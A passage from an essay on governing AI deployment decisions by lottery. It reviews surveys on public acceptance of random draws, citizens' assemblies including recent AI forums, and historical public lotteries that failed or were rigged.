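| United Kingdom | 34 | 66 |
| United States | 50 | 64 |
| China | 61 | 69 |
| India | 62 | 70 |

The committee had the higher average rating in every country, but opinions of the lottery varied much more between countries. In most countries, the most common rating for the lottery was at or near zero. Ratings also differed by politics, averaging 50 among people on the right and 28 among people on the left. A developer with users around the world therefore can't assume that a draw acceptable in one country would be acceptable in another.

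Random assignment is a strength of the survey, because nobody's opinion of one method could depend on having just read about the other. But the two methods differed in more than the use of chance. The committee had medical information that the lottery didn't use, and the wording implied that it could identify the nurses who would benefit most. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that respondents might have rated the methods more equally if they had known how hard it is to identify those nurses. The committee was also explicitly independent of the clinic, while the lottery had no such guarantee. The 24-point gap could therefore reflect a wish to use medical evidence, distrust of the clinic, dislike of chance, or all three.

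An earlier study of Dutch university students, which Thomas and colleagues describe, did more to hold need constant. The students considered two patients who would both die without treatment, but only one hospital bed was available. Most said the two were equally deserving, and 36% thought a coin toss would be fair, but only 17% chose to use one. The others picked a patient themselves. They had no information that a coin toss would have ignored, so their choices look more like reluctance to leave a life to chance.

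People's feelings about a method may also affect what they do next. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found that people whom a lottery had first passed over were 22% more likely to refuse a vaccine later than people who didn't know how the choice had been made. Refusals were even more common among people passed over under some priority rules, including one that favoured areas with more infections. A lottery can therefore cause less resentment than a rule based on need, even if more people approve of the rule in principle.

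Bueno and colleagues compared a lottery with other methods in a face-to-face survey of 2,000 people across Brazil in July 2022. Everyone heard about a housing programme that was limited to families below a certain income but still had more applicants than homes. The researchers then told each person, at random, that the government would prioritise the neediest families, prioritise those who had waited longest, or hold a public lottery.

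| Share of respondents who agreed | Need | Waiting time | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method is just | 81% | 72% | 55% |
| The programme improves people's lives | 90% | 87% | 71% |
| It would select those most in need | 70% | 66% | 59% |

The lottery lowered people's opinion of the whole programme as well as of the selection method, which the researchers hadn't expected. Its poor result against the queue is more informative than its result against selection by need, because a queue doesn't prioritise the neediest families either. Even this comparison doesn't isolate dislike of chance, since many people think waiting earns someone a place. A majority still called the lottery just, so the results don't show that Brazilians reject such draws outright.

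The researchers also conducted 15 long interviews with applicants in Rio, which help explain the low support. Several applicants thought that officials should visit people's homes or check their finances to find out who needed help most. One supporter of the lottery said it was fair as long as everyone who entered was in an equal position. The programme had already limited entry to people on low incomes, but many applicants didn't think everyone who passed that test was equally deserving.

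The organisers of a deployment draw could face the same objection. They might remove the options they consider unsafe and treat the rest as equally acceptable, while some stakeholders still see large differences in risk. Getting stakeholders to agree on the shortlist may therefore increase acceptance more than explaining why the draw is fair.

### Objections to randomised experiments

A routing mixture avoids choosing a single winner, but people may object to it for a different reason. It resembles an A/B test, in which a company gives randomly chosen users one of two versions of a product and compares the results. In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, Meyer and colleagues (2019) found that people often rated such tests as inappropriate even when they thought it appropriate to give either version to everyone. The studies covered nine areas, including healthcare and the design of self-driving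 cars.

The effect appeared even when participants had no reason to prefer one version, and even when the untested policies also left each person's treatment to chance. If that is right, people object to the experimenting as well as to the randomness, and a mixture intended as a permanent compromise might bother them less than a test would.

In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) soon disputed the finding. They identified a problem in the statistical analysis, and correcting it removed the effect in all seven scenarios they tested. In their own research, people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked the worse of its two policies. An experiment can seem more unpopular than either version it tests, even if nobody dislikes experiments themselves. If 20% of people object to version A and a different 20% object to version B, then 40% have a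 reason to object to a test that uses both.

To separate the two explanations, researchers have to ask the same person about both versions and the test. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) did this in the five studies of *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*. They concluded that people can approve of both policies and still object to an experiment that compares them.

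In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, Mazar and colleagues (2023) repeated one of the original studies, ran six variations on it, and concluded that the effect was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the exact repetition had reproduced the effect perfectly. They pointed out that the variations had changed several things at once, such as asking participants to judge several hospitals instead of one. The exchange suggests that the effect exists in some settings and that nobody yet knows how common it is.

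Even a few people who dislike being assigned a chatbot version at random would cause trouble for the yes-or-no method of finding an acceptable mixture. In the model of Choo and colleagues, anyone who accepts both versions also accepts every mixture of them. These people could accept both versions and reject every mixture. Their objection would show up when the software proposed a mixture, but the software could not represent it as a score and a threshold. Before using the method, an organiser should ask stakeholders whether they object to routing itself.

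*Strengthening research preparedness for crises*, a study of Norwegian government agencies, lists political concern about public reluctance among the obstacles to randomised policy trials. *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, an article from the Danish business school Aarhus BSS, reports the 2019 paper's warning that policymakers who expect objections might give up on such trials or run them in secret. A developer could also be tempted to hide a routing mixture, since most users can't tell which version answered them. But stakeholders who found out later would have good reason to distrust the developer's next proposal.

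### Distrust of whoever runs the draw

These studies reveal least about distrust as a reason for opposing a lottery. In Rio, distrust wasn't the main problem. The federal lottery has drawn numbered balls in public since 1962, and only two of the 15 applicants interviewed mentioned rumours of rigging. Some praised the lottery because it kept officials from choosing the winners. Support was still below half among non-winners, so a trustworthy draw isn't enough to make a lottery popular.

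More surprisingly, the lottery did little to reassure the wider public. In the national experiment, Bueno and colleagues asked whether people with political connections would have a better chance of getting a home. The answers for the lottery and for selection by need differed by only about 2 percentage points, which could easily have been due to chance. Preventing favouritism is one of the main arguments for drawing lots, but most respondents either didn't think of it or didn't believe it.

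None of the experiments kept the draw the same while changing who ran it. Bouacida and Foucart, like Rio, used official lotteries that neither the organisers nor the participants could influence, so both studies probably understate the distrust a developer would face if it ran its own draw. A developer has a commercial interest in the outcome, and stakeholders who suspect it of ignoring safety concerns would have little reason to believe its account of a private draw. A direct test would describe the same draw to all participants, but tell half that the developer would run it and half that an independent body would. Researchers could also give some participants proof that the draw was honest and measure whether it changed their minds.

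### Draws over policies and AI systems

Most of this evidence concerns scarce goods, and support for a draw over a shared policy could be higher or lower. People judging a housing lottery ask whether the applicants have equal claims, but for an AI release they would also ask whether the options are equally good. A stakeholder who thinks open release is dangerous won't accept that it deserves a chance just because others want it. But stakeholders who expect to lose every vote have more to gain from a draw than a poor family has from a housing lottery that might pass it over despite its greater need.

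Heitzig and colleagues studied a choice that applied to a whole group, but the options were only different ways of dividing money. A 1996 Swiss survey by Frey and Oberholzer-Gee on where to put nuclear waste is a closer comparison, because a waste site, like the release of a risky system, exposes some people to danger for the benefit of others. Bueno and colleagues report that citizens rated a lottery poorly even though the possible sites were similarly suitable. Bouacida and Foucart mention related survey evidence in which only a market was less acceptable than a lottery. Bueno and colleagues also cite experiments by Keren and Teigen in which people were reluctant to use chance for very important matters, as many would consider a major release to be.

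No study seems to have asked people whether they would accept a draw over the release of an AI system. Meyer and colleagues' self-driving car scenario was about testing a design, so it bears more on routing than on a one-off draw. Bueno and colleagues mention research showing that people's acceptance of AI systems that make public decisions depends partly on how biased and transparent they think the systems are. That could help predict reactions to AI mediation, but it doesn't show whether people would object to a random choice at the end of it.

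A survey could fill part of this gap fairly cheaply. Researchers could describe open release, staged release and withholding, ask people which they prefer, and then tell them that a majority vote, an expert panel or a draw had selected one of the three. If the researchers randomized both the method and the result, they could measure how much people's approval of each method depends on getting the option they prefer. They would need to tell some respondents that experts considered all three options equally safe. Otherwise, it would be hard to know whether people who objected to the draw disliked chance or wanted the decision to rest on evidence. Respondents would still be judging an imaginary release, and people who had to live with the result might well judge the draw more harshly if they lost.

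## The record of assemblies chosen by lot

Supporters of deployment lotteries can point to citizens' assemblies, a growing political use of chance. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) counted more than 40 organisations running such assemblies in over 25 countries. Some of the recommendations have gone to parliaments and referendums, so assemblies have a public record that lotteries over policies lack. But chance decides only who serves on an assembly, and it is unclear how much of that record would apply to a lottery between policies.

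### How organisers draw the members

The draw usually has two stages. Organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people, then draw the panel from those who accept. Typical response rates are between 2% and 5%, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, and some groups, such as university graduates, accept more often than others. To correct for this, organisers set quotas. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.

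Quotas usually rule out giving every volunteer the same chance of a seat. Suppose 100 people volunteer for 20 seats, and 70 of them are graduates, compared with 40% of the population. To match the population, the panel needs 8 graduates and 12 non-graduates, so each graduate has about an 11% chance of a seat and each non-graduate has a 40% chance.

A careless selection method can make volunteers' chances more unequal than the quotas require. Suppose a panel of two must contain one man and one woman, and one graduate and one non-graduate. The pool has nine graduate women, nine non-graduate men, one non-graduate woman and one graduate man. The last two can serve only with each other, so they appear in one of the 82 possible panels. If the organisers pick a panel uniformly at random, these two each have a 1.2% chance of serving and everyone else has an 11% chance. If the organisers instead give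 that one panel a 10% chance and divide the other 90% equally among the other 81, all 20 volunteers have a 10% chance.

Flanigan and colleagues' LEXIMIN algorithm finds the second kind of solution in large pools. It raises the lowest chance of selection as far as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. Large pools allow too many panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few valid ones and calculates the fairest probabilities for them. It then finds the valid panel that would improve fairness most, adds it and recalculates. When no new panel would help, it draws one panel using the final probabilities. This draw is mathematically the same as a lottery over deployment options, with panels in place of policies.

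They tested LEXIMIN on the pools of ten real assemblies against an older algorithm, which adds members one at a time and tries to avoid breaking a quota later. Four of the ten show the range of results:

| Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, older algorithm | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% or less | 2.6% |
| 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% or less | 2.4% |
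| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% or less | 32.5% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% or less | 20.0% |

In nine of the ten pools, the older algorithm gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. These people tended to have several traits that were overrepresented among the volunteers, and they would probably have had a low chance in most pools for the same assembly.

Researchers still disagree about the goal of the draw. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) describes drawbacks of the way LEXIMIN builds a list of panels, and proposes making the draw as random as the quotas permit. With no other conditions, this gives every valid panel the same chance, which again produces the 1.2% in the two-person example. Organisers who want to avoid that can first fix each volunteer's chance of selection and then randomise as much as possible.

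Members also drop out. Organisers often name replacements, but *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) instead describes how to choose a panel that should still fit the quotas after some people leave.

None of these methods reaches people who ignored the invitation, and quotas correct only for traits that the organisers measure. A panel on AI could match the population in age, sex and education and still have too many members who find AI exciting.

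### British Columbia

In 2004, the government of British Columbia asked an assembly chosen by lot whether the province should change the way it elects its legislature. The draw produced one man and one woman from each of the 79 electoral districts, and the organisers added two Indigenous members. The assembly's final report, *Making Every Vote Count* (2004), gives its mandate as assessing different models for electing the legislature. The government had promised to hold a referendum on any change the assembly recommended. The subject suits ordinary citizens better than politicians, who have a personal interest in the rules that elected them.

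Members spent most of the year studying voting systems and holding public hearings. They then chose between a mixed system and the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates and each district elects several of them. The single transferable vote won by 123 votes to 31, and members then voted 146 to 7 to recommend it to the province.

Ratner explains in *The BC Citizens' Assembly* that the proposal needed 60% of the vote in the referendum. It failed in May 2005 with 57.7%, despite winning a majority in 77 of the 79 districts. When the province voted again in 2009, support fell to 39%.

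About 95% of the assembly had backed a plan that 58% of voters then supported and most voters later rejected. This gap isn't surprising, since members had spent months on the subject and the voters hadn't, but it means that a panel's near-unanimity is a poor forecast of what everyone else will accept. The threshold the government chose also mattered, because a simple majority would have been enough to change the system in 2005.

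### Ireland's success and its defeats

Ireland put a near-total ban on abortion into its constitution in 1983. By 2016 public opinion had moved, but even fairly progressive politicians avoided the subject for fear of alienating voters, according to Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*. Parliament set up an assembly to consider abortion and several other questions. Its 99 citizens and government-appointed chairperson heard 25 experts and reviewed 300 submissions on abortion over five sessions, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *The Irish abortion referendum*.

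In April 2017 the members voted 51 to 38 to replace the ban with a clause letting parliament legislate on abortion, as The Irish Post's *Irish Citizens' Assembly votes overwhelmingly in favour of abortion in Ireland* reported. In a further vote, 64% supported access to abortion on request. The votes were not binding. The University Times' *Citizens’ assembly overwhelming endorses dramatic increase in abortion access* (2017) explained that parliament still had to decide whether to hold a referendum. Parliament held one in May 2018, and 66.4% of voters chose to remove the ban.

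It is hard to say how much credit the assembly deserves. De Londras and colleagues (2018), in *Reforming abortion law*, think its result helped push politicians into a referendum, as did enormous popular demand after decades of campaigning, adverse international rulings and women's deaths. The referendum might have passed without an assembly, though perhaps later and with a more cautious proposal.

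The random selection was also less careful than the official description suggests. Early in 2018, officials found that a recruiter for the polling company had signed up seven replacement members through personal contacts. The seven had joined after the abortion votes, so they couldn't have changed those results.

In 2021 a second assembly of 99 citizens, this time on gender equality, recommended extending the constitution's protection of the family beyond married couples and replacing a passage about a woman's "life within the home". The government drafted an amendment on each point and put both to voters in March 2024. About 68% rejected the family amendment, and 74% rejected the care amendment, which would have replaced the passage about the home.

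Those votes were an imperfect test of the assembly because the government had changed the members' proposals. The assembly wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the wider community. The government's text said only that the state would "strive" to support care within families, which disappointed some people who preferred the original. Whoever writes the final text can leave out what the members agreed on, and voters who object to that text may not care that an assembly discussed the subject.

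### France's climate convention

President Emmanuel Macron called the French convention in 2019 after the yellow vest protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. Its 150 members, drawn by lot, had to find socially fair ways of cutting France's greenhouse gas emissions to 40% below their 1990 level by 2030. Macron promised to send their proposals "without filters" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulation. Carbone 4, a climate consultancy, notes that he kept three "wild cards", each of which let him refuse a proposal.

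The members approved 149 measures, and Macron committed to following up 146 of them. *Deliberating on climate action* (2021), a study based on observation of the debates, reports that members worked closely with the steering board and with technical and legal experts, and that a strong emphasis on consensus left little room to express dissent. The approval of so many measures may therefore make the members look more united than they were, which is a concern for an organiser who wants to know where stakeholders disagree.

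Macron did not keep his promise. The climate bill that reached parliament contained fewer than half of the proposals, according to DW. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, an independent analysis from the London School of Economics, found that the government had implemented 20% of the recommendations, and concluded that the convention had more influence than people generally assume. Carbone 4 counted 18 proposals adopted unchanged, 26 not adopted at all and the rest adopted in part, and thought the result fell far short of expectations. The two assessments are closer than they sound, because they differ mainly over how much partly adopted measures should count.

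The members were less divided. Modern Ghana's *Citizens' panel slams French government response* reported that at their last meeting they gave the government 3.7 out of 10 overall, and 2.5 for its chances of reaching the emissions target. On Ovadya and colleagues' scale, Macron had promised something close to level 2, a decision subject to a limited veto, but the members got something closer to level 1, which is only advice. A developer that convened an assembly on a release could just as easily treat its decision as advice, unless it had signed an agreement that prevented this.

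### Whether outsiders accept the result

Most people never sit on an assembly, so its legitimacy depends largely on people who weren't there, some of whom may not know it exists. In France, a June 2020 poll cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2020) found that seven in ten people had heard of the convention's proposals. In British Columbia, many voters knew little about the assembly. Fred Cutler, Richard Johnston and colleagues surveyed voters during the 2005 campaign and found that those who knew more about it were more likely to vote for its plan. Learning about the assembly may have won people over, or people who already liked reform may have paid more attention.

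Seeing an assembly's members as ordinary people seems to make the pu​blic more likely to consider it legitimate. In a Northern Ireland survey, James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien (2020) found that people who thought of the members as like themselves also tended to consider the process more legitimate. A lottery over policies lacks this advantage because it has no members to identify with.

Jean-Benoit Pilet, Damien Bol and colleagues surveyed people in 15 Western European countries for *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition* (2023). Support for the assemblies was highest among people with less education, little confidence in their own political abilities and a low opinion of political elites. It also depended on whether respondents expected an assembly to produce a policy they wanted. People who are fed up with politicians may therefore welcome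 an assembly, then turn against it if it disagrees with them.

This also happens outside assemblies. Peter Esaiasson, Mikael Persson and colleagues (2019) ran many experiments on how people respond to official decisions, and found that whether people got the result they wanted affected their acceptance far more than the procedure did. The winners and losers of Rio's housing lottery differed similarly.

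How a government responds to an assembly's recommendations also affects how people feel about politics. For *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (2023), Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere described decisions to 3,102 people in Belgium. Compared with when politicians had decided alone, political support was higher when the government had consulted an assembly and adopted all its recommendations, and lower when it had adopted none of them. A developer that isn't prepared to follow an assembly's advice may do better not to convene one.

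These were reactions to short descriptions, and someone who has followed an assembly for months might feel differently. Still, random selection seems to add a modest amount of legitimacy, which a bad result or a broken promise can easily outweigh.

### Assemblies and forums on AI

AI companies and public bodies have both tried versions of assemblies chosen by lot, though several used no lottery in the strict sense. The table lists the main ones since 2023.

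| Exercise | Participants | Who chose the question | What happened to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta forum on generative AI, 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | Meta | Informed Meta's decisions |
| Meta forum on generative AI, 2024 | 887 in five countries | Meta | Informed Meta's decisions |
| OpenAI survey on model behaviour, 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | OpenAI | OpenAI decided what to adopt |
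| Industry-wide forum on AI agents, 2025 | 503 in India and the United States | Stanford and six companies | Informed the companies |
| Assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | A university chose AI, and members chose the issues | Advisory |
| Assembly in Snohomish County, 2026 | 29 or 40 | The county | The county council decides |

Meta runs its forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Polling firms recruit a representative sample of people, who read briefing materials, talk in groups of eight to ten on a platform with an AI moderator, and question experts. They answer the same survey before and after. They don't write joint recommendations or vote on a decision, so the result measures informed opinion. Meta says an earlier forum on bullying in virtual reality played a direct role in its decision to offer a tool that mutes abusive speech.

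Meta also decides which topics are suitable. They must be significant, difficult and broad, where "broad" means affecting a whole category of policy and "not just a single product". A forum on whether to release one particular model would seem too narrow.

The industry-wide forum of November 2025 dealt more directly with deployment. According to *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in asking how companies should develop and deploy AI agents. Participants were happy with agents doing low-risk tasks and wary of medical and financial uses, but they became more open to these if the user had to approve the final action. A vote between "release" and "withhold" would not record this kind of conditional answer. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, describes the findings but names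 no product that changed because of them. Stanford planned another forum for 2026 with more companies.

OpenAI began by funding outside experiments, and its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes ten grants of $100,000 to teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. Several of the lessons would apply to any deployment assembly. Many teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. People recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and most teams struggled to reach people with poor internet access. In every session, one team found a small group who thought it was wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. Majority voting gave this group results it strongly disliked, and lottery voting is meant to help persistent minorities like this one.

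OpenAI's later exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), was a survey. About 1,000 people ranked possible answers to prompts that the company had selected, and researchers compared the rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The rankings agreed with the rules about 80% of the time. Where they differed, researchers and AI models drafted changes to the rules. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. The participants did not deliberate with one another, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not taken the final proposals back to them.

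The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised the grant programme, thinks these companies have proved that consultation works and then failed to use it. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she complains that OpenAI's programme led to nothing on the scale the company's reach would allow. Anthropic didn't repeat its Collective Constitutional AI exercise for the new constitution it published in January 2026. A small internal team wrote that document with help from a few outside experts and the model itself.

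The Swiss exercise was a full citizens' assembly. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers, based at a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire, and 177 of those volunteered for four days of meetings. The organisers chose the 40 members by a weighted draw and drew again to replace people who declined. This corrected some of the bias among the volunteers. People with a university education, for example, made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire, 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the members.

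The members wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and a tax on companies whose AI permanently eliminates jobs. They were very satisfied with the process and left with a somewhat better opinion of AI, but said they did not support AI making decisions in their place. Anyone planning to settle a dispute with mediation software should probably take that seriously. In the questionnaire, only 10% of respondents had high trust in technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 57% for universities and research institutes, so an assembly convened by a developer would start at a disadvantage.

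The spring 2026 assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, considered how the county government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports 40 members, while KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports 29, perhaps because some of those selected didn't finish. The members approved 35 of more than 50 proposals and presented their report to the county council on 8 July, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. The council can turn the proposals into law. According to the Daily Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*, the council was expected to say which proposals it would carry out and why it refused the others. This commitment is modest, but it goes further than any the companies have made, and people can check whether the council keeps it.

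Many more assemblies have been proposed. An Irish parliamentary committee has recommended one on AI (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*), and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* argues for a permanent one in the United Kingdom. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want a global assembly to help decide how fast the most advanced systems should develop. They argue that rival companies and governments would slow down together if each could trust the others to do so, and that this requires a witness they all believe. Evaluators hired by the companies can't be that witness for a rival government.

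Speed is a problem for all of these plans. British Columbia's assembly took most of a year, and even Switzerland's four-day assembly needed weeks of recruitment. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of its planned launch, too late to convene an assembly. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests a better division of labour, in which an assembly sets limits in advance, officials act quickly within them, and an assembly later reviews whether they acted legitimately. A developer could ask an assembly which risks would rule out an open release, and leave each decision under those rules to people who can read the test results that week.

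### The argument over rule by lot

Some philosophers would give assemblies much more power. In *Against Elections* (2014), Alexander Guerrero argues that elections control politicians only if voters know what the politicians are doing, which on most issues they don't. Organised interests know, and they can pay for campaigns. Guerrero would replace the elected legislature with many assemblies drawn by lot, each responsible for a single area of policy. Their members would hear experts, consult the public and make law. They would have no campaigns through which anyone could buy influence, and they would have time to learn the subject.

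Guerrero's diagnosis seems to fit AI policy well. The subject is technical, most voters can't follow it closely, and the AI companies have a great deal of money and most of the relevant information. Their information advantage would be a problem for an assembly too, because its members would depend on experts, many of whom work for the companies or used to.

Cristina Lafont (2020), in *Democracy without Shortcuts*, objects that binding assemblies would require everyone else to defer blindly. The members may resemble the public when they arrive, but learning and debate change their minds, as intended. By the end they hold views that the public has had no chance to consider. An outsider who disagrees can't vote them out and has no reason to think that they decided as she would have. Lafont would use assemblies to challenge authorities and start public debates, and leave the decision to institutions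 that all citizens can influence. British Columbia fits this worry well, because most voters in 2009 did not share the conclusion that nearly all the members had reached in 2004.

In *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati argue that an equal chance of being selected is a poor substitute for an equal vote. Everyone who votes has a small share of power at every election and can increase it by joining a party. Under rule by lot, a few people have a great deal of power and the rest have none until the next draw, and most of them will never be selected. The same objection applies to random ballot, although everyone does submit a ballot before the draw.

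Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick (2021), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, doubt that choosing members by lot would prevent capture by special interests. Elections let voters look for competent and public-spirited candidates, and give winners who want re-election a reason to behave well. Selection by lot provides neither safeguard. Lobbyists would have to wait until after the draw to approach members, but those members would have no voters to fear and would return to private life afterwards, perhaps to a job a lobbyist had offered them.

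Guerrero could answer that elected politicians also find jobs in the industries they regulated, and that auditing a few hundred members is easier than policing every campaign. This has some force, but it shows that protection would come from auditing as much as from random selection. The assemblies described here can't settle the matter, since none made law. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* notes that governments have used the vast majority of assemblies to inform policymaking. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to sortition and deliberation, and too little to the lasting publics that shape how people behave together.

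### From drawing people to drawing policies

All three of the best-known assemblies ended in votes. After nearly a year of work, British Columbia's members chose between two voting systems, each with supporters, by vote rather than by lot, and then explained their choice to the province.

Equal chances also make sense for choosing members but not for choosing policies. No volunteer has a better claim to a seat than another, apart from the adjustments that quotas require, so it is right to even out their chances, as LEXIMIN does. Deployment options have no claim to equal treatment, and one of them may be much more dangerous than the rest. An option's supporters may have a claim to influence. That is the argument for lottery voting, but assemblies provide no evidence for it.

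An assembly's result depends partly on luck. Suppose the public prefers staged release to open release by 55% to 45%, and discussion changes nobody's mind. A simple random panel of 40 would still have a majority for open release about one time in five. With 150 members, this would happen less than one time in ten, while drawing a single ballot would choose open release 45% of the time. Assembly organisers want to reduce this kind of luck, and larger panels and quotas both help, whereas a lottery over policies deliberately uses chance to make the decision.

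Lafont's objection is stronger against such a lottery than against an assembly, because people who lose a draw can be told only the odds, with no reasons to dispute. People who disagree with an assembly can read its reasons and campaign against the weak ones, as opponents did before the Irish and Canadian referendums. If people are reluctant to defer to 99 fellow citizens who studied a question for five weekends, they have less reason to defer to a random draw.

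An assembly could still use a lottery. It might examine several release plans, reject the dangerous ones, and find itself evenly split between two it considered equally safe. It could then recommend a draw between them and explain why. The losers would have reasons for the shortlist and for the odds, and the draw would decide only what the members could not settle by reasoning.

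## Public lotteries that worked, failed or were abandoned

If an assembly recommended a draw between two release plans, somebody would still have to run it properly. Governments have drawn lots to decide who goes to war and who may move to another country, and some of those draws went badly wrong. Sometimes the draw itself failed, either because it was less random than the organisers claimed or, in one case, because an insider rigged it. In other cases the draw worked, but people had manipulated the list of entries or objected to leaving the matter to chance.

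| Lottery | What it decided | Problem | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military draft, 1969 | Order of call-up by birthday | Faulty randomness | Statisticians analysed the results | The results stood, and officials redesigned the next draw |
| US diversity visas for 2012 | Who could apply for a visa | Faulty randomness | Entrants compared notes online | The government annulled the draw and held another |
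| American state lotteries | Cash jackpots | Fraud | Nobody would say who owned a winning ticket | Prison, and repayments to four states |
| US H-1B work visas | Which workers employers could apply for | Manipulated entry, then objection to equal chances | The government counted duplicate entries | One entry per worker, then odds weighted by wage |
| British Academy small grants | Which good proposals got money | None widely reported | – | The academy kept using the draw |

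### Capsules and code that didn't mix

On 1 December 1969, American officials drew 366 capsules from a bowl, one for each possible birthday, to set the order in which men would be drafted for the Vietnam War. The first capsule held 14 September, so men born on that day would be called first. Pentagon experts thought that a man whose birthday was drawn after the first 200 would probably escape the draft, according to We Are The Mighty's *How the Vietnam draft wasn't as random as you think*.

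*Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971) describes how officials mixed the capsules poorly for the 1970 US draft lottery. They put January's capsules in a box, added February's, pushed the two groups together with cardboard, and repeated this for each later month. January's capsules were mixed 11 times and December's once. An officer then shook the box and carried it up three flights of stairs, and the man in charge counted the climb as further mixing. Nobody stirred the capsules once they were in the bowl, and the people drawing them mostly took from the top.

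Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, shows how much this mattered. Of the 183 birthdays in the second half of the year, 109 were among the first 183 drawn, compared with 74 of the 183 birthdays in the first half of the year. A fair draw would produce a gap that large less than once in 2,000 attempts. The *New York Times* reported the statisticians' complaints about five weeks after the draw, and a doctoral student sued, but the government kept the results. It mixed the capsules much more thoroughly for the next draw, and Starr finds no sign of bias in that one.

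Officials had made nearly the same mistake in 1940. They poured 9,000 numbered capsules into a bowl in batches of about a hundred, roughly in order, and stirred them with a paddle that witnesses thought too short to reach the bottom. No number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws, which is practically impossible by chance. The director of the draft explained the cause in a report to the president, so the government had a written account of the problem before it happened again 29 years later.

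Computerised lotteries can also fail to randomise. The American diversity visa programme gives people from countries with low immigration to the United States a chance to apply for permanent residence. For 2012, the State Department received almost 15 million petitions and selected 100,000 people to compete for 50,000 visas. Its software was supposed to number the petitions, shuffle them within each region and take as many as it needed from the top. According to the federal appeals court ruling *Smirnov v. Clinton* (D.C. Circuit, 2012), a new program skipped the shuffle, so 98% of the people selected had applied in the first two days of a 30-day entry period.

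The US State Department posted the results of its 2012 diversity visa lottery on 1 May 2011. The next day a Ukrainian entrant wrote on an immigration message board that every winner seemed to have applied on 5 or 6 October. The department closed the website on 5 May and annulled the draw on 13 May, but about 22,000 people had already learned that they had won. Some had quit their jobs, sold land, or married so that a partner could come with them. The department held a second draw in July. The winners estimated that each of them had about two-thirds of a 1% chance of being picked again, which meant that about 150 of the 22,000 could expect to win a second time.

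Some of them sued, arguing that the first draw was random because nobody had intended the pattern. In *Smirnov v. Clinton*, the earlier ruling in the case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument and held that the law required a process giving every entrant an equal chance. A lottery over release policies usually has unequal odds, so the equivalent standard would require each option to have exactly its published probability of being chosen. A draw skewed by an unforeseen accident would not meet that standard.

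The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) traced the fault to poor testing. The department had replaced a commercial program that had worked for years with one that a single contractor wrote, tested and installed. The faulty program passed because the tests checked only that the number of winners was correct in each region and in total, not whether the order was random.

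People noticed these faults because each draw produced a long list of results, whereas a one-off draw over deployment policies produces only one. Suppose a developer promised open release a 45% chance, but its software would always select it. Outsiders could not detect the fault from the result alone, because a fair draw would also select open release nearly half the time. Running the software thousands of times beforehand would expose an accidental fault like the State Department's.

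The two cases also show how hard it is to correct a bad draw. Keeping the 1969 results was unfair to men born late in the year, while annulling the visa draw hurt people who had already changed their lives because of the result. The appeals court pointed out that reinstating the first winners would by then have been at least as unfair to the winners of the second draw. An organiser should therefore announce in advance which faults would void a draw, and leave time to find them before anyone acts on the result. That delay matters most if one possible outcome is publishing a model's weights.

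### An insider who knew the numbers

Eddie Tipton was security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which supplied several American state lotteries with the computers that drew their winning numbers. He also wrote the computers' software. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *State of Wisconsin v. Eddie R. Tipton* (2016), a criminal complaint, alleges that the machines in Wisconsin worked normally on most days but produced predictable numbers on certain dates. Before one of those dates, in December 2007, Tipton gave his friend Robert Rhodes cards with sets of numbers to play. Rhodes won a $2 million jackpot and took it as a single payment of about $783,000 after tax.

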